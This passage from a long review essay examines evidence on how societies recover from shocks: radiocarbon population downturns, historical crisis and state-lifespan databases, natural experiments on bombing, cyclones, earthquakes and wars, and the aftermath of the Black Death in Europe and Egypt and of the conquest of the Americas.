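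The recovery score also gives odd results when a population outgrows its starting level. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and then rises to 150 scores −0.11, lower than the 0 it would get for staying at 60. In the Caribbean, Korea and the Central China Plains, 11 downturns had negative scores. Riris and colleagues recognise that these populations recovered unusually fast, but they still treat the scores as low in their models.

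The sample also included only regions where earlier studies had reported at least one downturn. A population that went ten thousand years without a downturn would have shown great resistance, the opposite of the main result. Leaving out such cases could make frequent downturns look more useful than they were.

Finally, the number of dated remains is only a rough measure of population. Archaeologists date what interests them, and older remains are more likely to have decayed. In 20 of the downturns, the most likely cause was a change in how much people moved around, so some of the population that seems to have been lost may have gone elsewhere or left fewer traces. The finding that most populations regained most of what they had lost also depends on the dates, but it doesn't depend on the frequency measure, so it is the better supported of the two findings.

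### Crises with no typical outcome

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) compares 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. The cases come from CrisisDB, which covers periods of political and social turmoil and is part of Seshat, a databank of historical information curated by archaeologists and historians. For each crisis, the researchers recorded which consequences followed, such as civil war, an epidemic, a loss of population or a reform of the constitution.

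The researchers found that the consequences were uncorrelated with one another. For example, a crisis with a civil war was no more likely than any other to bring an epidemic. An earlier version of the paper, *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024), also found that a society's territory, religion, administrative size and period of history did little to predict the consequences. The researchers conclude that there is no typical crisis.

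The cases vary widely in severity. France in the late sixteenth century suffered repeated civil wars, massacres, epidemics, famine and the assassination of a king, and more than 3 million people died. In the eighth century, ruling families of different religions competed for power in Indonesia's Medang kingdom, mostly without violence.

This result counts against any theory in which every crisis passes through the same stages to the same end, but it does not show that outcomes are random. With 168 cases, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15, so the data can rule out strong links but not weak ones. The database may also miss epidemics that no chronicler mentioned, and such errors usually make real links look weaker. The sample includes only crises that historians had already identified, so droughts and failed revolts that did little harm are probably under-represented.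 Size and religion are also poor measures of how well a government worked, which may matter more.

### Four crises that reform contained

Some of the same researchers then looked closely at four mild cases from the 168 (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025, *Crises Averted*). All four societies had violent unrest, along with the rising hardship and elite rivalry that structural-demographic theory treats as warning signs, but they avoided the worst outcomes.

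| Society and dates of crisis | Main reforms | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early Roman Republic, 494–287 BCE | Land for poorer citizens, an end to bondage for debt, officials to represent commoners | No major popular unrest for over a century, then civil wars that began with a political murder in 133 BCE |
| England, 1819–1838 | Labour laws and, later, votes for more men | No revolution, and later laws that extended the reforms |
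| Russia, mid-nineteenth century | Freedom for the serfs | The tsar's assassination in 1881 and the dynasty's fall in the early twentieth century |
| United States, 1914–1939 | Income tax, union rights, pensions, unemployment insurance | Little unrest until the 1970s |

*When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, lists three internal factors that the team identified. Many powerful people accepted losses of wealth or privilege. The reforms addressed several grievances at once. The state also had the capacity to enforce and sustain them.

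The United States illustrates all three. After a 1914 strike ended in bloodshed at Colorado mines he partly owned, John D. Rockefeller Jr. began to bargain with elected representatives of his workers. The federal government introduced an income tax, which raised revenue and reduced the largest fortunes. During the Great Depression, it used its larger powers to create public works, pensions and unemployment insurance.

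Russia had the weakest combination. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs against the wishes of most landowners, and his compromises with them left many peasants with less or worse land than before. The state also lacked the money, officials or perhaps the will to support the reform with public spending. Hoyer and colleagues accept that Russia may have delayed its crisis rather than averted it.

All four states also had advantages that did not come from reform. Each had expanded its territory in the decades before its crisis, which gave it more resources to distribute. Rome settled citizens in colonies on conquered land, and England sent large numbers of people overseas. Both often faced war or the threat of it, which gave the rich a reason to keep ordinary people healthy and loyal enough to fight. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that without such rivalry, elites might not have supported reform.

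The researchers chose four successes, which show that severe hardship and violent unrest need not end in civil war. These cases cannot show how much each of the three factors improves a society's chances, because the researchers did not examine the failures in the same detail. Many collapsed states may have had generous elites and broad reforms too. The researchers also did not calculate the overall level of political stress for the four, so these societies may have been under less pressure than the ones that broke down.

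Knowing the outcome may also affect the judgements. Historians can easily describe the same concession by the rich as far-sighted if the crisis ended peacefully and as too little, too late if it ended in revolution. In a fair test, people who didn't know the outcomes would score the elites' behaviour in all 168 crises.

The dates assigned to a crisis can vary too. In a 2023 paper, some of the same researchers dated England's Chartist crisis, named after a movement for workers' political rights, to 1838–1857. In *Crises Averted*, it ends in 1838.

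### The same bad weather with different results

*Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) examines why societies under the same environmental stress fared so differently. A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that interact, much like a synchronous failure. During the Little Ice Age, a cold period of several centuries, England and France both suffered failed harvests, and both had political upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s. Climate alone doesn't seem to explain why upheavals happened when and where they did, because France also had a series of revolutions between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was milder, and England had none.

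China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) is a better comparison because it is one state at two times. In the eighteenth century, the government kept state granaries and moved food to districts in need, and several serious droughts and famines caused little unrest. By the nineteenth century, the population had outgrown the farmland, corrupt officials had let the granaries decay, and the examination system had left many educated men without posts. Droughts and famines were much like those of the century before, but instability rose sharply. Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed the examinations, led the Taiping rebellion of 1850–1864, perhaps the bloodiest civil war in history. Even this comparison is not a clean test, because rivalry with Britain and other foreign powers had also grown.

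In the late sixteenth century, the Ottoman Empire faced cold, famine, plague, rebellion and the eastern Mediterranean's longest drought in six centuries. The state survived, partly because it maintained its irrigation works and food distribution systems. But parts of the empire, especially in Anatolia, lost half or more of their people between the 1580s and the 1630s. The Ottomans would therefore count as a success in a database that records whether a state survived, even though a radiocarbon record of Anatolia might show a severe downturn.

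The third case, Monte Albán in southern Mexico, was the leading city of its valley for over a thousand years. In its early centuries it had no obvious palaces, the houses of rich and poor differed little in size, and residents could use many of its plazas and temples. After about 800 CE, the houses of the elite grew larger and images of individual rulers became more prominent. People then left for other towns, some in drier parts of the valley, so drought alone can hardly explain the move.

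Hoyer and colleagues support this case with earlier data on 26 cities in Mexico and Central America. The cities whose public spaces and buildings suggested more collective government generally prospered for longer. Shared government may help a city survive, but a city that prospers for five centuries also has more time and money to build plazas, so the plazas could be a result of its long prosperity.

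### How long states last

A larger dataset covers the lifespans of states. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how Kemp and an assistant compiled the start and end dates of more than 440 states from sources including Seshat and an encyclopedia of empires. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed 324 of these states, from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, as well as 291 states and other polities in Seshat itself.

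They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long people live. A survival curve shows the share of states that still exist at each age. From the curve, researchers can calculate the risk that a state of a given age will end in the next year. If the risk is the same at every age, a state that has lasted 200 years is as likely to end next year as a new one. The table uses invented figures to show the shapes of the curves. It compares a constant risk of 0.4% a year with a risk that climbs steadily from 0.1% at the founding to 0.7% after 200 years and then stays there.

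| Years since founding | Still standing, constant risk | Still standing, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 78% |
| 200 | 45% | 45% |
| 400 | 20% | 11% |

In both databases, the real pattern resembled the rising one, with risk climbing for about two centuries and then levelling off. This conflicts with an earlier study of 42 empires, which found a constant risk. It also conflicts with an idea that Roman describes, popularised by Nassim Taleb, that the longer a human institution has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

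According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), an adult's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, whereas a state's risk of collapse eventually stops rising, which lets a few states last for millennia. The headline of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is therefore misleading, because nothing special happens to a state at 200. The average risk could also stop rising while each state keeps growing weaker, if fragile states disappear early and leave mostly sturdy ones.

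The early rise in risk could partly reflect missing records. A kingdom that lasted only ten years may have left no trace, and without such cases young states look safer than they were. Scheffer and colleagues got similar results from both databases, but this agreement is weaker evidence because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS. The databases also omit some of the best-known collapses. Kemp excluded all city-states, along with the Maya, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui, because he could not be sure they were states or because their dates were too uncertain.

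### Why the end of a state is not the ruin of its people

"Termination" in these data covers very different events. Kemp counts a Chinese general seizing the throne, Rome changing from republic to empire, and a government disappearing along with its writing and cities. Members of the team write in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the risk still rose with age when they left out dynasties, which often end in a quarrel over the succession. They also used both early and late estimates for disputed dates. Scholars could place the end of the Byzantine Empire in the seventh century, in 1204 or in 1453, which changes its calculated lifespan by centuries.

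Many people's lives changed little when their state ended, and some people were better off without it. The BBC article cites an estimate that inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the way to the highest level possible. A survival curve doesn't measure inequality or how the end of a state affected people. It also doesn't show whether or how quickly they rebuilt, because a state leaves the data once it ends.

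Two studies measured recovery among the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo peoples of what is now the south-western United States. Shortly before a collapse, these populations took longer to recover from droughts and other shocks. The Pueblo peoples went through several such cycles, which ended around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. Slower recovery from small shocks may therefore be a warning of a larger failure, though two groups of early farmers are little evidence for how large states behave.

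### Predictors found in more than one dataset

The most widely shared finding is that the type of shock does not predict the outcome well. Riris and colleagues found no detectable difference between causes, and Hoyer and colleagues found that some societies collapsed under bad weather while others survived it. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, told Washington State University that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on the society they hit. This is his interpretation of the survival analysis, which did not compare causes. None of the datasets includes a shock that struck every continent at once, or one that killed nearly everyone.

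Several of the CrisisDB cases feature a government that could gather and share out resources, through granaries in China, irrigation in the Ottoman Empire and income tax in the United States. The 26 Mexican and Central American cities offer some further evidence that this ability matters, if shared public works are a sign of it. But nobody has yet scored it across all 168 crises, and the comparison of cities shows only a correlation.

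Inequality and competition among elites appear in the Monte Albán and Qing China cases. Kemp, who compiled MOROS, called inequality "the master variable behind crisis and collapse" in an interview reported by NZCity. MOROS doesn't record inequality, so its lifespan data can't confirm this.

Kemp reports that empires of over a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years on average, while territory size was a weak predictor of the consequences of crises in CrisisDB. Both findings can be true, since a large empire may break up sooner without suffering more when it does.

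Past experience has opposite effects in different data. Populations with frequent downturns seemed to recover better, but states became more likely to end as they aged, and the Pueblo peoples recovered more slowly as each collapse approached. This may be because farming communities learn from repeated hardship while their governments accumulate debts, rivals and privileges. No dataset follows both a population and its government through the same series of shocks, so this is a guess.

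## Natural experiments: cities and economies after war and disaster

Historical databases cover very different societies, so it is hard to separate the effect of a shock from the effect of the society it hit. This is easier with a natural experiment, an event that struck some places and spared similar ones, often by luck, so that the spared places show roughly what would have happened without the shock. Economists have studied bombing campaigns, storms and earthquakes this way, using censuses and income figures. In some of these studies the damaged places caught up within about two decades, while in others they never did.

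### Bombed cities and districts

American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War and killed about 300,000 people. About four in five of the country's larger cities were almost undamaged, often for reasons unrelated to their economies. Sapporo was out of range. American planners spared Kyoto for its historical importance. Kokura escaped because cloud hid it, and the crew bombed Nagasaki instead.

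Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to estimate how much the bombing had cut each city's growth between 1940 and 1947, and checked whether the worst-hit cities grew faster afterwards. If the damage were permanent, wartime losses would have no connection to later growth, and if it were temporary, each 1% of growth lost in the war would return as an extra 1% later.

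By 1960 the extra growth was 1.05% for each 1% lost, which is a full recovery. When Davis and Weinstein adjusted for each city's prewar growth rate, the figure was 0.76% by 1960 and 1.03% by 1965. The typical city therefore took 15 to 20 years to regain its place among Japanese cities.

Most of the lost population had fled and could go home, since an average of only 1% of residents died in the 144 cities with casualties. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test because the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of the people in Hiroshima and 8.5% of those in Nagasaki, so returning residents alone could not have made up the loss. Both cities still grew by more than half between 1947 and 1960, and government money for rebuilding accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Davis and Weinstein argue that people came back because the advantages of each site, such as a harbour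 or a flat plain, had survived the bombs.

According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found in 2004 that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, but that those in East Germany did not follow the same pattern.

Vietnam was far poorer than Japan or Germany, and the United States and its allies dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs there as fell in Europe and the Pacific in the Second World War. Some economists expect such damage to cause a "poverty trap", in which people are too poor to save and so can never rebuild. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, looked for such a trap in 584 districts. About 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets had fallen on a tenth of these districts.

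American commanders did not choose targets at random. For example, they rarely bombed the poor north-western provinces because these were close to China. Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could therefore make bombing look harmless, or even helpful. To avoid this problem, Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the old border between North and South Vietnam, where the fighting was heaviest. Foreign powers agreed on that line in 1954 and could as easily have chosen the 16th or 18th parallel.

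By 1999, heavily bombed districts in Vietnam were no poorer, less literate or less densely populated than others. The estimated effect of an average amount of bombing, compared with none, ranged from a 1.9 percentage point fall in the poverty rate to a 3.5 point rise, when the average rate was 41%. Heavily bombed provinces were still somewhat poorer in 1992–93, but spending per person then grew about one percentage point a year faster there. Nobody knows how deep the initial loss was, because there are no reliable local figures for the 1970s and 1980s.

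The government put extra investment into heavily bombed areas in the early 1980s, so market forces alone did not produce the recovery. Quang Tri, the most heavily bombed province, still had high poverty, which may mean that extreme damage lasts. Comparing districts also cannot detect harm that the war did to all of them. Average income in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, which escaped the war, though Miguel and Roland accept that many other differences could explain the gap.

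### Storms and financial crises

Studies of whole countries have given less hopeful results. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, used weather records to reconstruct the winds of about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008, because governments' damage figures depend on how rich and well run a country is. Storms vary by chance from year to year, so they could compare each country's growth before and after a strike with its growth in calmer years.

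Growth slowed slightly for about fifteen years after a cyclone and did not speed up afterwards. Twenty years after a cyclone at the 90th percentile of strength, income per person was 7.4% lower than it would otherwise have been. Rich and poor countries both suffered such losses, but countries with less experience of cyclones lost more. This evidence fits the suggestion by Riris and colleagues that people learn from repeated shocks, and avoids the problems with their measure of frequency. Even in countries with more experience, losses added up because each new storm struck before the country had recovered from the last.

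Hsiang and Jina compared cyclones with other shocks, taking several of the figures from Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, a study of crises in a large set of countries:

| Shock | Loss of income per person | Years after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war | 3.0% | 10 |
| Currency crisis | 4.0% | 10 |
| Weaker limits on a ruler's power | 4.0% | 10 |
| Cyclone, 90th percentile | 7.4% | 20 |
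| Banking crisis | 7.5% | 10 |
| Cyclone, 99th percentile | 14.9% | 20 |

Cerra and Saxena found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but not after financial crises. Their estimate of the loss from civil war is probably much too low. Mueller (2012), in *Growth Dynamics*, a comment on their paper, argued that they had recorded the wars in a misleading way. With the correction, the average civil war cut output by 18%, more than any other crisis they studied. In a blog post about the original results, the economist Blattman pointed out that the loss was three times as deep, and very persistent, when civil war coincided with a turn to authoritarian rule. He guessed that this combination permanently reduces investment.

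The estimated cyclone losses may also be too large. Hsiang and Jina's simulation of a world without cyclones implies that storms alone should make the Philippines grow 6.2 percentage points a year more slowly than China, but the actual difference was 5.6 points. If storms explained all of it, China's economic reforms would have made no difference, which is hard to believe. Hsiang and Jina themselves advise caution about these simulations.

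How cyclones affect economic growth is still an open question. *Climate Shocks, Cyclones and Economic Growth* (Bakkensen and Barrage, 2025) re-examined the earlier methods in a single global dataset and estimated the effects of cyclones on productivity and capital separately. One difficulty is that different measures of storm risk, such as deaths and destroyed capital, can be related to growth in opposite ways.

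### Earthquakes followed by revolution

Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*, helped to explain why some disasters leave lasting losses and others do not. For each stricken country, they built a "synthetic control", a mix of countries that had escaped such a disaster, weighted to match the stricken country's income in the years before the disaster. They estimated the damage as the gap between the country's income and that of the mix afterwards.

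"Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth" ranked disasters by the share of the population killed. Those below the top 1% had no detectable effect on income. Only four in the top 1% had usable data: Nicaragua in 1972, Honduras in 1974, Iran in 1978 and the Dominican Republic in 1979. Ten years later, average income in these countries was 10% below its level at the time of the disaster, while the paper estimates that without the disasters it would have been about 18% above that level.

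Iran and Nicaragua, which both had revolutions in 1979, accounted for the whole loss. Honduras and the Dominican Republic had no revolution, and their incomes showed no significant effect. Nicaragua's income dipped slightly for one year after its earthquake and had almost recovered when the revolution came, after which it fell much further.

The earthquakes may have helped cause the revolutions. Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza, diverted relief money to build luxury homes for the National Guard, which cost him support among businessmen and the middle class. In Iran, relief work after the earthquake helped Ayatollah Khomeini's followers organise. Cavallo and colleagues say they cannot prove either link, and two cases are little basis for a general rule. Iran was also at war with Iraq from 1980, and Nicaragua soon had a civil war, so revolution alone may not explain the losses.

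These results need not contradict Hsiang and Jina's. A loss that reaches 7% after twenty years would be smaller after ten, and comparisons of a few countries could easily miss it. Cavallo and colleagues show that most disasters do not ruin an economy, but they cannot rule out a slow, modest loss.

### Wars since 1946

The broadest recent study is the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), which covers 170 outbreaks of conflict and 158 endings between 1946 and 2024. It compares countries entering or leaving a war only with countries that had been at peace for at least five years. Output fell by about 3% in the first year of a war, 7% within five years and 11% after ten. On average, these losses were larger than those after financial crises or severe natural disasters.

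Where peace lasted at least five years, the recovery had raised output by 3.8% after five years, about half of the typical five-year loss. Where fighting resumed sooner, output did not recover. Lasting peace may not explain all of this difference, because countries with improving economies may also be less likely to return to war.

The choice of wars probably made the losses look somewhat larger than they were. Balima and colleagues asked a language model whether each conflict had had a large impact on the economy, checked the answers by hand, and left out those that had not. This is close to selecting cases by their outcome, which weakened many studies of ancient collapse. When they put the smaller conflicts back in, the average loss was somewhat smaller but still clear.

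Balima and colleagues found little sign of the surge of investment that Solow's growth model predicts after a war. Workers returned to their jobs, but productivity hardly improved. Firm-level data showed the same pattern, and firms that were short of money had the weakest recovery. The researchers suspect that owners feared more fighting and could not borrow enough to rebuild.

### Why the results differ

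Some studies measure recovery against the old level and others against the old trend, and a slow loss shows up only against the trend. Suppose income is $10,000 per person and would normally grow by 50% in twenty years, to $15,000. A cyclone at the 90th percentile leaves it 7.4% lower, at $13,890. The loss builds up over fifteen years, slowing growth from about 2% a year to 1.5%, so income never falls below its old level. But it ends up $1,110 a year per person below its old trend, and that gap keeps growing in dollars as the economy grows.

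Hiroshima had more inhabitants in 1955 than in 1940, so it regained its prewar population within ten years of the bomb. But Japan's population had grown by more than a fifth in the meantime, so Hiroshima's share of it was still smaller than before the war. Davis and Weinstein measured recovery by share of the national population, which is one reason their recovery times are longer than a count of inhabitants would suggest.

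Their measure also misses any loss that all cities shared. If the war had made every Japanese city a third smaller, each would have kept its share and seemed unharmed. A city can also regain its share by attracting people from elsewhere in the country, whereas a country can attract people only from abroad. Evidence that cities recover is therefore weaker evidence about whole countries.

Recovery also depends on the kind of loss. Bombing in Japan destroyed buildings but left most workers, skills and sites in place. A banking crisis destroys no buildings and kills almost nobody, yet its losses lasted longer in Cerra and Saxena's data than those of a civil war. It damages credit and the confidence that a loan or an investment will pay off, both of which the firms in the IMF study also lacked after wars.

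Some of the differences in recovery probably depend on whether the state kept working, but the evidence is thin. Japan kept its civil service under American occupation, and Vietnam's government could direct money to damaged districts. Iran and Nicaragua changed their political and economic systems within a few years. East Germany is harder to explain, because it had a strong state but its bombed cities fared differently. Central planning does not seem to be the reason, since Vietnam also had a planned economy until the late 1980s and its bombed districts caught up.

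Outside money is easy to underestimate because comparisons of cities cannot measure help that all of them received. Japan spent little on rebuilding particular cities, but food aid, income support and subsidies to industry went to damaged and undamaged places alike. In the IMF data, foreign aid rose during major wars while private foreign investment fell. In Ukraine, for example, exports of goods fell sharply after Russia's invasion in 2022, but aid and money sent home by Ukrainians abroad helped to cover imports that year.

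### Neighbours and associations

None of these studies explains why two neighbourhoods with the same damage and the same government can recover at different speeds. The American political scientist Daniel Aldrich argues that much of the difference comes from social ties, meaning how well people know and trust each other and whether they have contacts in government. His book *Building Resilience* (2012) compares communities hit by the same disaster, with cases including the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

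In Kobe, wards where residents had set up more non-profit organisations per person regained their population faster. This predicted recovery better than the amount of damage or the wealth of the ward. Aldrich also describes how residents of the Mano neighbourhood formed bucket lines and put out fires, while people in Mikura watched their homes burn. Mano's residents had campaigned together against pollution for decades.

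After the 2004 tsunami, villages in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu with strong local councils and links to officials and charities received more aid, and these ties helped the villages as a whole to recover. But the councils often left out women, Muslims and Dalits (the people at the bottom of the caste system), which made it harder for them to recover.

After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Tōhoku, north-eastern Japan, Aldrich and the economist Yasuyuki Sawada compared death rates in more than 130 coastal cities, towns and villages. The rates ranged from zero to about one in ten. Higher waves killed more people, but places with stronger social ties had lower death rates. Neighbours who knew who needed help could get them to higher ground, so this is evidence about resistance to the shock rather than recovery from it.

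Aldrich's evidence is weaker than that of a true natural experiment because social ties were not randomly assigned to towns. Places with many associations may also have had better local leaders or more stable populations. Trust is hard to measure, so he relied on substitutes such as counts of organisations, and Kobe has only nine wards to compare. Still, in each case, people who could organise themselves and had contacts outside the area got help sooner.

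### An unharmed world outside

All these places could draw on areas the disaster had spared. Hiroshima took in people from the rest of Japan, and Tamil Nadu received aid from the rest of India and from abroad. Even wars did only modest damage outside the countries where they were fought. In the IMF study, neighbouring countries and major trading partners lost about 1% of output or less in the first two years, and the loss then faded.

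The disasters were also small next to a global catastrophe. Cavallo and colleagues ranked a natural disaster in the top 1% if it killed more than 233 people per million, or about one in 4,300. The worst of their cases, the 1972 earthquake in Nicaragua, may have killed about one in 250. Hiroshima lost a fifth of its people, but Japan as a whole lost a far smaller share in the bombing.

The method has this limit because it compares places that a shock hit with places it largely spared. Cavallo and colleagues could estimate the effect of an earthquake only because other countries had escaped one, and Davis and Weinstein needed Kyoto and Sapporo to measure what had happened to Osaka. If a disaster hit most countries at once, researchers would have few unharmed places for comparison and, as Homer-Dixon and colleagues warned, few places would be able to help.

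## Natural experiments: societies after mass death

Epidemics kill people without damaging buildings, unlike bombs and storms. Conquests and massacres can also kill a large part of a population, and they often destroy its government. Most of the figures below come from *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), but those for Cambodia and COVID-19 are common estimates.

| Event | Share of people killed | How long it took |
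|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | About 0.2% of the world | 2020–2021 |
| Influenza of 1918 | 3–5% of the world | About two years |
| Rwandan genocide | 11% of the country | About 100 days in 1994 |
| Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia | A fifth to a quarter of the country | 1975–1979 |
| Black Death | 40% of Europe | 1347–1352 |
| European diseases in the Americas | 75–90% of the population | About a century |

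### The Black Death in Europe

Plague reached the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347, on ships from the Crimea. Fleas passed the bacterium from black rats to people, and about 70% of those infected died. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) call the epidemic an unusually "pure" shock, because it left buildings and livestock unharmed and no government sent aid afterwards. A town's death rate also depended largely on luck. Trento, in northern Italy, lost about 80% of its people and nearby Verona about 45%, while Milan lost relatively few.

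These figures are less exact than they look. The sources give a percentage for 177 of the 274 places with an estimate. For another 49, the researchers turned chroniclers' words into numbers, counting "decimated" as 80% and "high" as 50%.

Most written records also come from a few regions of western Europe, and many of them concern towns, although at least three quarters of Europeans lived in the countryside. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues looked for evidence in pollen instead, in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (2022). They collected 1,634 samples from lakes and wetlands at 261 sites in 21 regions, and compared the century before the plague with the century after it. Growing grain by hand takes a lot of labour, so if half the villagers had died, cereal pollen should have fallen sharply, and pollen from shrubs and trees should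 have risen as these plants took over the empty fields.

Farming declined in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. It held steady or expanded in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe. As expected, the method showed decline in Sweden and growth in Poland, two regions historians already knew well, where church tax payments followed the same trends.

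The pollen conflicts with some of the written evidence. Jedwab and colleagues put Spain's losses at 50–60%, but Izdebski and colleagues found little sign of a farming decline there. Pollen reflects ploughing rather than deaths, so a region that lost many people but attracted settlers could look unharmed. The samples are 58 years apart on average, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the first plague from those of later outbreaks. There is also too little pollen data to test central and northern England or the Low Countries. Still, it is now hard to defend treating the death rate in Florence or an English manor as typical of the whole continent.

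Jedwab and colleagues followed 165 cities, which held about 60% of western Europe's urban population. For every additional ten percentage points of its people that a city lost to plague, its population fell 8.7 percentage points more between 1300 and 1400. Two centuries after the plague, the difference had vanished, partly because people moved in from places that had suffered less. The data give city sizes only once a century before 1700, so we can't tell from them whether a typical city took 120 years or 190 to recover.

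Cities varied widely around this average. Those that regained their size had good farmland nearby or lay on a coast, a river, an old Roman road or an established trade route. Others shrank permanently. Cities also recovered more slowly where the land suited sheep and cattle, which need fewer workers than grain. This resembles the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the advantages of the site outlasted the disaster. In medieval Europe, though, survivors could also choose among half-empty places, and they moved to the better ones.

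### England and Egypt

Solow's growth model implies that output per person should rise after mass death. The plague had that effect in England, but in Egypt it ruined the farm economy for at least two and a half centuries.

In *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005), the historian Stuart Borsch compares the two countries because their economies were about the same size before the plague and both depended on farming. Borsch argues that the landholding system largely decided how well each recovered.

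English lords mostly held their estates for life and passed them to their heirs. After the plague they had too few workers for their land. The Crown and Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but a lord who obeyed could lose his tenants to a neighbour who paid more. Wages rose, rents fell, and grain became cheaper because the population had fallen faster than the harvest. *Thirty Years after Lopez, Miskimin, and Udovitch* (Borsch 2004) adds that the lower demand for grain freed land for sheep. Peasants with money to spare bought more cloth, and England began to export finished cloth in place of raw wool.

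The Mamluks, a military elite, ruled Egypt and paid each officer with the revenue of certain villages. The officer lived in the city, left the villages to officials, could not pass them on to his children and might lose them at any time. He therefore had good reason to take what he could at once and little reason to repair anything. Acting together, the Mamluks also kept rents high, replaced paid work with forced labour, and diverted irrigation taxes to themselves.

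This did so much damage because Egyptian farming depended on constant upkeep. Borsch (2014), in *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt*, explains how the system worked:

1. The Nile rose about seven metres in late summer, and canals led the water into huge basins.
2. Earth dikes held the water there for 40 to 50 days, so that it soaked into the soil and left fertile mud behind.
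3. The farmers let the water drain away and sowed the winter crop.
4. Each spring, labourers dredged the silt from the canals and rebuilt the broken dikes.

The large regional canals and dikes alone needed about 120,000 men a year. The amount of work depended on the length of the canals, not the size of the population. Suppose a district has 2,000 men and needs 400 of them each spring. If plague kills half the men, the district still needs 400, which is now two in every five instead of one.

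By the early fifteenth century, floods that would once have been dangerously high were leaving fields dry, because silt blocked the canals and the dikes leaked. In 1432 the same flood drowned some villages and left others without water. Basins were linked in chains of up to eight, so one broken dike could empty the rest. The system could work poorly for decades and then fail across a whole district, and each failure made the next repair more expensive. Borsch estimates that farm output had fallen to about half its 1315 level by 1400 and to 42% by 1517. In 1597 it was still only 45%.

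Historians dispute several parts of this account:

- **Wages.** Borsch thinks that Egyptian wages had fallen by the middle of the fifteenth century. Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014), in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, found that unskilled workers in Cairo earned more after the plague. By their figures, a day's pay bought about 7 kg of wheat in 1323 and 9 kg in 1385, but only 5.6 kg in 1430. So the two accounts may fit together, with an early gain that faded as grain grew dearer. Pamuk and Shatzmiller had only about a dozen wage records for two centuries, all from towns.
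- **Output.** The figure for 1400 comes from treasury receipts, which could have fallen because officials collected less, not only because farmers grew less.
- **Deaths.** Borsch's 2004 comparison assumes that each country lost half its people. Estimates for England are close to that. For Egypt, many historians suggest a quarter to a third at first, and perhaps 40% or more after the later outbreaks.
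- **Culture.** Hattox (2007), in a generally favourable review of the book, thinks Borsch dismissed cultural differences too quickly. He also notes that Borsch relied on other historians for the English half of the comparison.

The effects of landholding and irrigation are also hard to separate when comparing only two countries. An unploughed English field became pasture and could return to grain later, whereas a neglected Egyptian dike could ruin fields downstream. English-style lords might have maintained the dikes better, but they would still have been short of workers. Plague also returned to Egypt about 28 times between 1349 and 1517, and the outbreak of 1430 killed some 90,000 people in Cairo alone.

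In a review of *The Black Death in Egypt and England*, Burke quotes the claim that England had "fully recovered by the year 1500". That is roughly true of farm output, but England's population had hardly begun to recover. In 1500 it was still only about half of what it had been two centuries earlier.

### The Americas after 1492

In the Americas, epidemics came with conquest. Smallpox broke out in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1520, and the city fell to Hernán Cortés and his many Indigenous allies the following year. In the Andes, an epidemic probably killed the Inca ruler in the 1520s, and his sons' civil war over the succession was ending when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532. New epidemics followed for generations.

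Estimates of how many people lived in the Americas in 1492 differ several-fold, and scholars also disagree about how much of the dying that followed was due to disease alone. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, the Taíno population collapsed under forced labour, hunger and violence before the first well-documented smallpox outbreak there in 1518. Starvation and mine work also make people more likely to die of an infection, so the causes cannot be cleanly separated.

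The size of the loss would have made recovery slow in any case. A population growing by 0.5% a year needs about 100 years to regain its size after losing 40% of its people, and about 460 years after losing 90%.

But numbers explain only part of the difference from Europe. Labour was at least as scarce in sixteenth-century Mexico as in fourteenth-century England, yet it did not make most survivors richer or freer. Spanish settlers received the right to demand tribute and work from whole communities. Officials later moved scattered villagers into new towns, where the colonial government could tax and supervise them more easily. Many Indigenous populations began to grow again in the seventeenth century, and many communities kept their languages, land and local councils. Most never regained their independence, but the Mapuche of southern Chile fought the Spanish to a standstill and kept their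 territory until the 1880s.

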